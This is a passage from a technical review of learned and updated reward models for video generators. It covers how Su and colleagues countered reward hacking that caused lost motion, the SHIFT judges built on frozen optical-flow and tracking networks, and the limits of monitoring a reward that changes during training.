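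How long a fixed reward lasted depended on which of the generator's layers supplied its features. Scorers built on four layers kept Dynamic Degree above 30 for 850, 510, 420 and 290 updates. Their correlations with image quality on generated videos fell in the same order, at 0.54, 0.43, 0.41 and 0.37. Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted the order less well, since the least accurate scorer outlasted another. Four scorers is a small sample, but the result supports testing a reward on the generator's own outputs.

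To keep the reward current, the researchers updated the small network ten times for every update to the generator. With $\ell$ as its raw score, $\hat x$ a generated video, $x^+$ a good real video and $x^-$ a poor real one, they minimized

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{\ell(\hat x)-\ell(x^+)}\big)+\tfrac12\ln\!\big(1+e^{\ell(x^-)-\ell(x^+)}\big)$$

The first term trains the network to rank good real videos above the generator's latest ones. With this term alone, the network could learn to recognize harmless traces of generation, so the second term also trains it to distinguish good real videos from bad ones.

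Updating the reward alone didn't prevent hacking. When training kept pushing the generator toward a score of 0.9, its videos first moved more and then almost stopped moving. Su and colleagues therefore added a relative target and a feature anchor to the generator's training. The target stops the push once a generated video scores as high as a real one for the same prompt, and the anchor pulls the generated video's internal features toward those of the real one.

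| Training, as reported by Su and colleagues | Step | Dynamic Degree | Image quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| Updated reward, fixed target of 0.9 | 300 | 89.6 | 63.8 | 95.6 |
| The same | 750 | 19.4 | 62.9 | 97.8 |
| Updated reward, relative target | 500 | 69.4 | 65.9 | 95.9 |
| Relative target and feature anchor | 600 | 81.9 | 61.2 | 91.4 |

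The relative target kept motion near its original level, while the feature anchor increased motion but somewhat reduced image quality and consistency. These findings come from the paper's full list of runs, but its main results give the complete method a Dynamic Degree of 86.72 and an image quality of 64.40. The full list seems more reliable, because no whole number of the benchmark's 72 videos gives 86.72%, whereas 59 videos give 81.9%.

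It is also unclear how much the updated reward contributed. The reward network could barely tell real videos from generated ones, and because of the relative target, it had no effect on 44% of the generator's updates. Much of the extra motion came from the feature anchor, which makes the generator imitate the movement in real videos. No run combined the relative target and the anchor with a fixed reward, and no anchored run continued to step 750, where the run with the fixed target had collapsed.

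### Learned judges on top of frozen networks

Developers can also keep a perception model frozen and train a judge on its measurements. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, used SEA-RAFT, a newer optical-flow network, to calculate how much of each pixel's change in brightness the estimated motion fails to explain:

$$\delta=\frac{\partial I}{\partial t}+u\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial h}+v\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial w}$$

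Here $I$ is brightness, $h$ and $w$ are the vertical and horizontal positions, and $u$ and $v$ are the estimated speeds in those directions. Minimizing $\delta$ directly produced blurry, static videos, which fits the earlier failures with warping error. A frozen clip has $\delta=0$ everywhere, but real videos don't, because of sensor noise and changing light.

Ye and colleagues therefore trained a network to distinguish the patterns of $\delta$ in real videos from those in generated ones. A motionless clip no longer gets the ideal score, because a blank pattern is unusual. A second judge assesses longer movements using the paths of randomly chosen points, which are tracked by CoTracker3, a frozen point-tracking network. Choosing new points each time makes it harder to optimize the generator for only a few paths.

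Training alternates between the two judges and the generator. The generator becomes more likely to make videos that the judges rate above average, while continued training on real videos limits its drift. The method also clips the judges' scores to a fixed range, so heavy-tailed errors can't produce unlimited gains. Ye and colleagues report that the method prevents the loss of motion that often follows ordinary fine-tuning. But the judges can detect only what the two frozen networks measure, so they might miss an unnatural texture that moves smoothly.

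Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a similar reward for still images in *The Image as Its Own Reward*. They trained a classifier on DINO features to distinguish reference images from the generator's current outputs, and used its score for reinforcement learning. In their human evaluation, people preferred the results to Flow-GRPO's. Gao and colleagues also improved the scores from held-out encoders when they added a learning encoder to their Fréchet distance, but not when they added a frozen copy of it.

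A reward that changes during training has no fixed scale, which makes training harder to monitor. A score of 0.7 at step 500 may mean something different from 0.7 at step 100, so developers can't look for the point where score and quality diverge. In Su and colleagues' anchored runs, real and generated videos scored almost the same throughout. This could mean the videos had become realistic or the judge was weak. Developers need a fixed evaluator outside the training loop, or a person, to determine which.

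Wang and colleagues also warn in their survey that a generator and judge that are updated together often develop the same blind spots. The judge learns from the generator's current outputs, so its training data may never include a failure that the generator has temporarily stopped producing.

Real data limits this drift, but the generator can pick up the data's flaws. Su and colleagues trained on low-resolution videos, and image quality fell from 70.4 to 66.2 even among clips that didn't move. They attribute this to the generator adopting the look of its training videos. Real recordings used to protect a generator from a bad reward therefore have to be at least as good as what the generator already makes.
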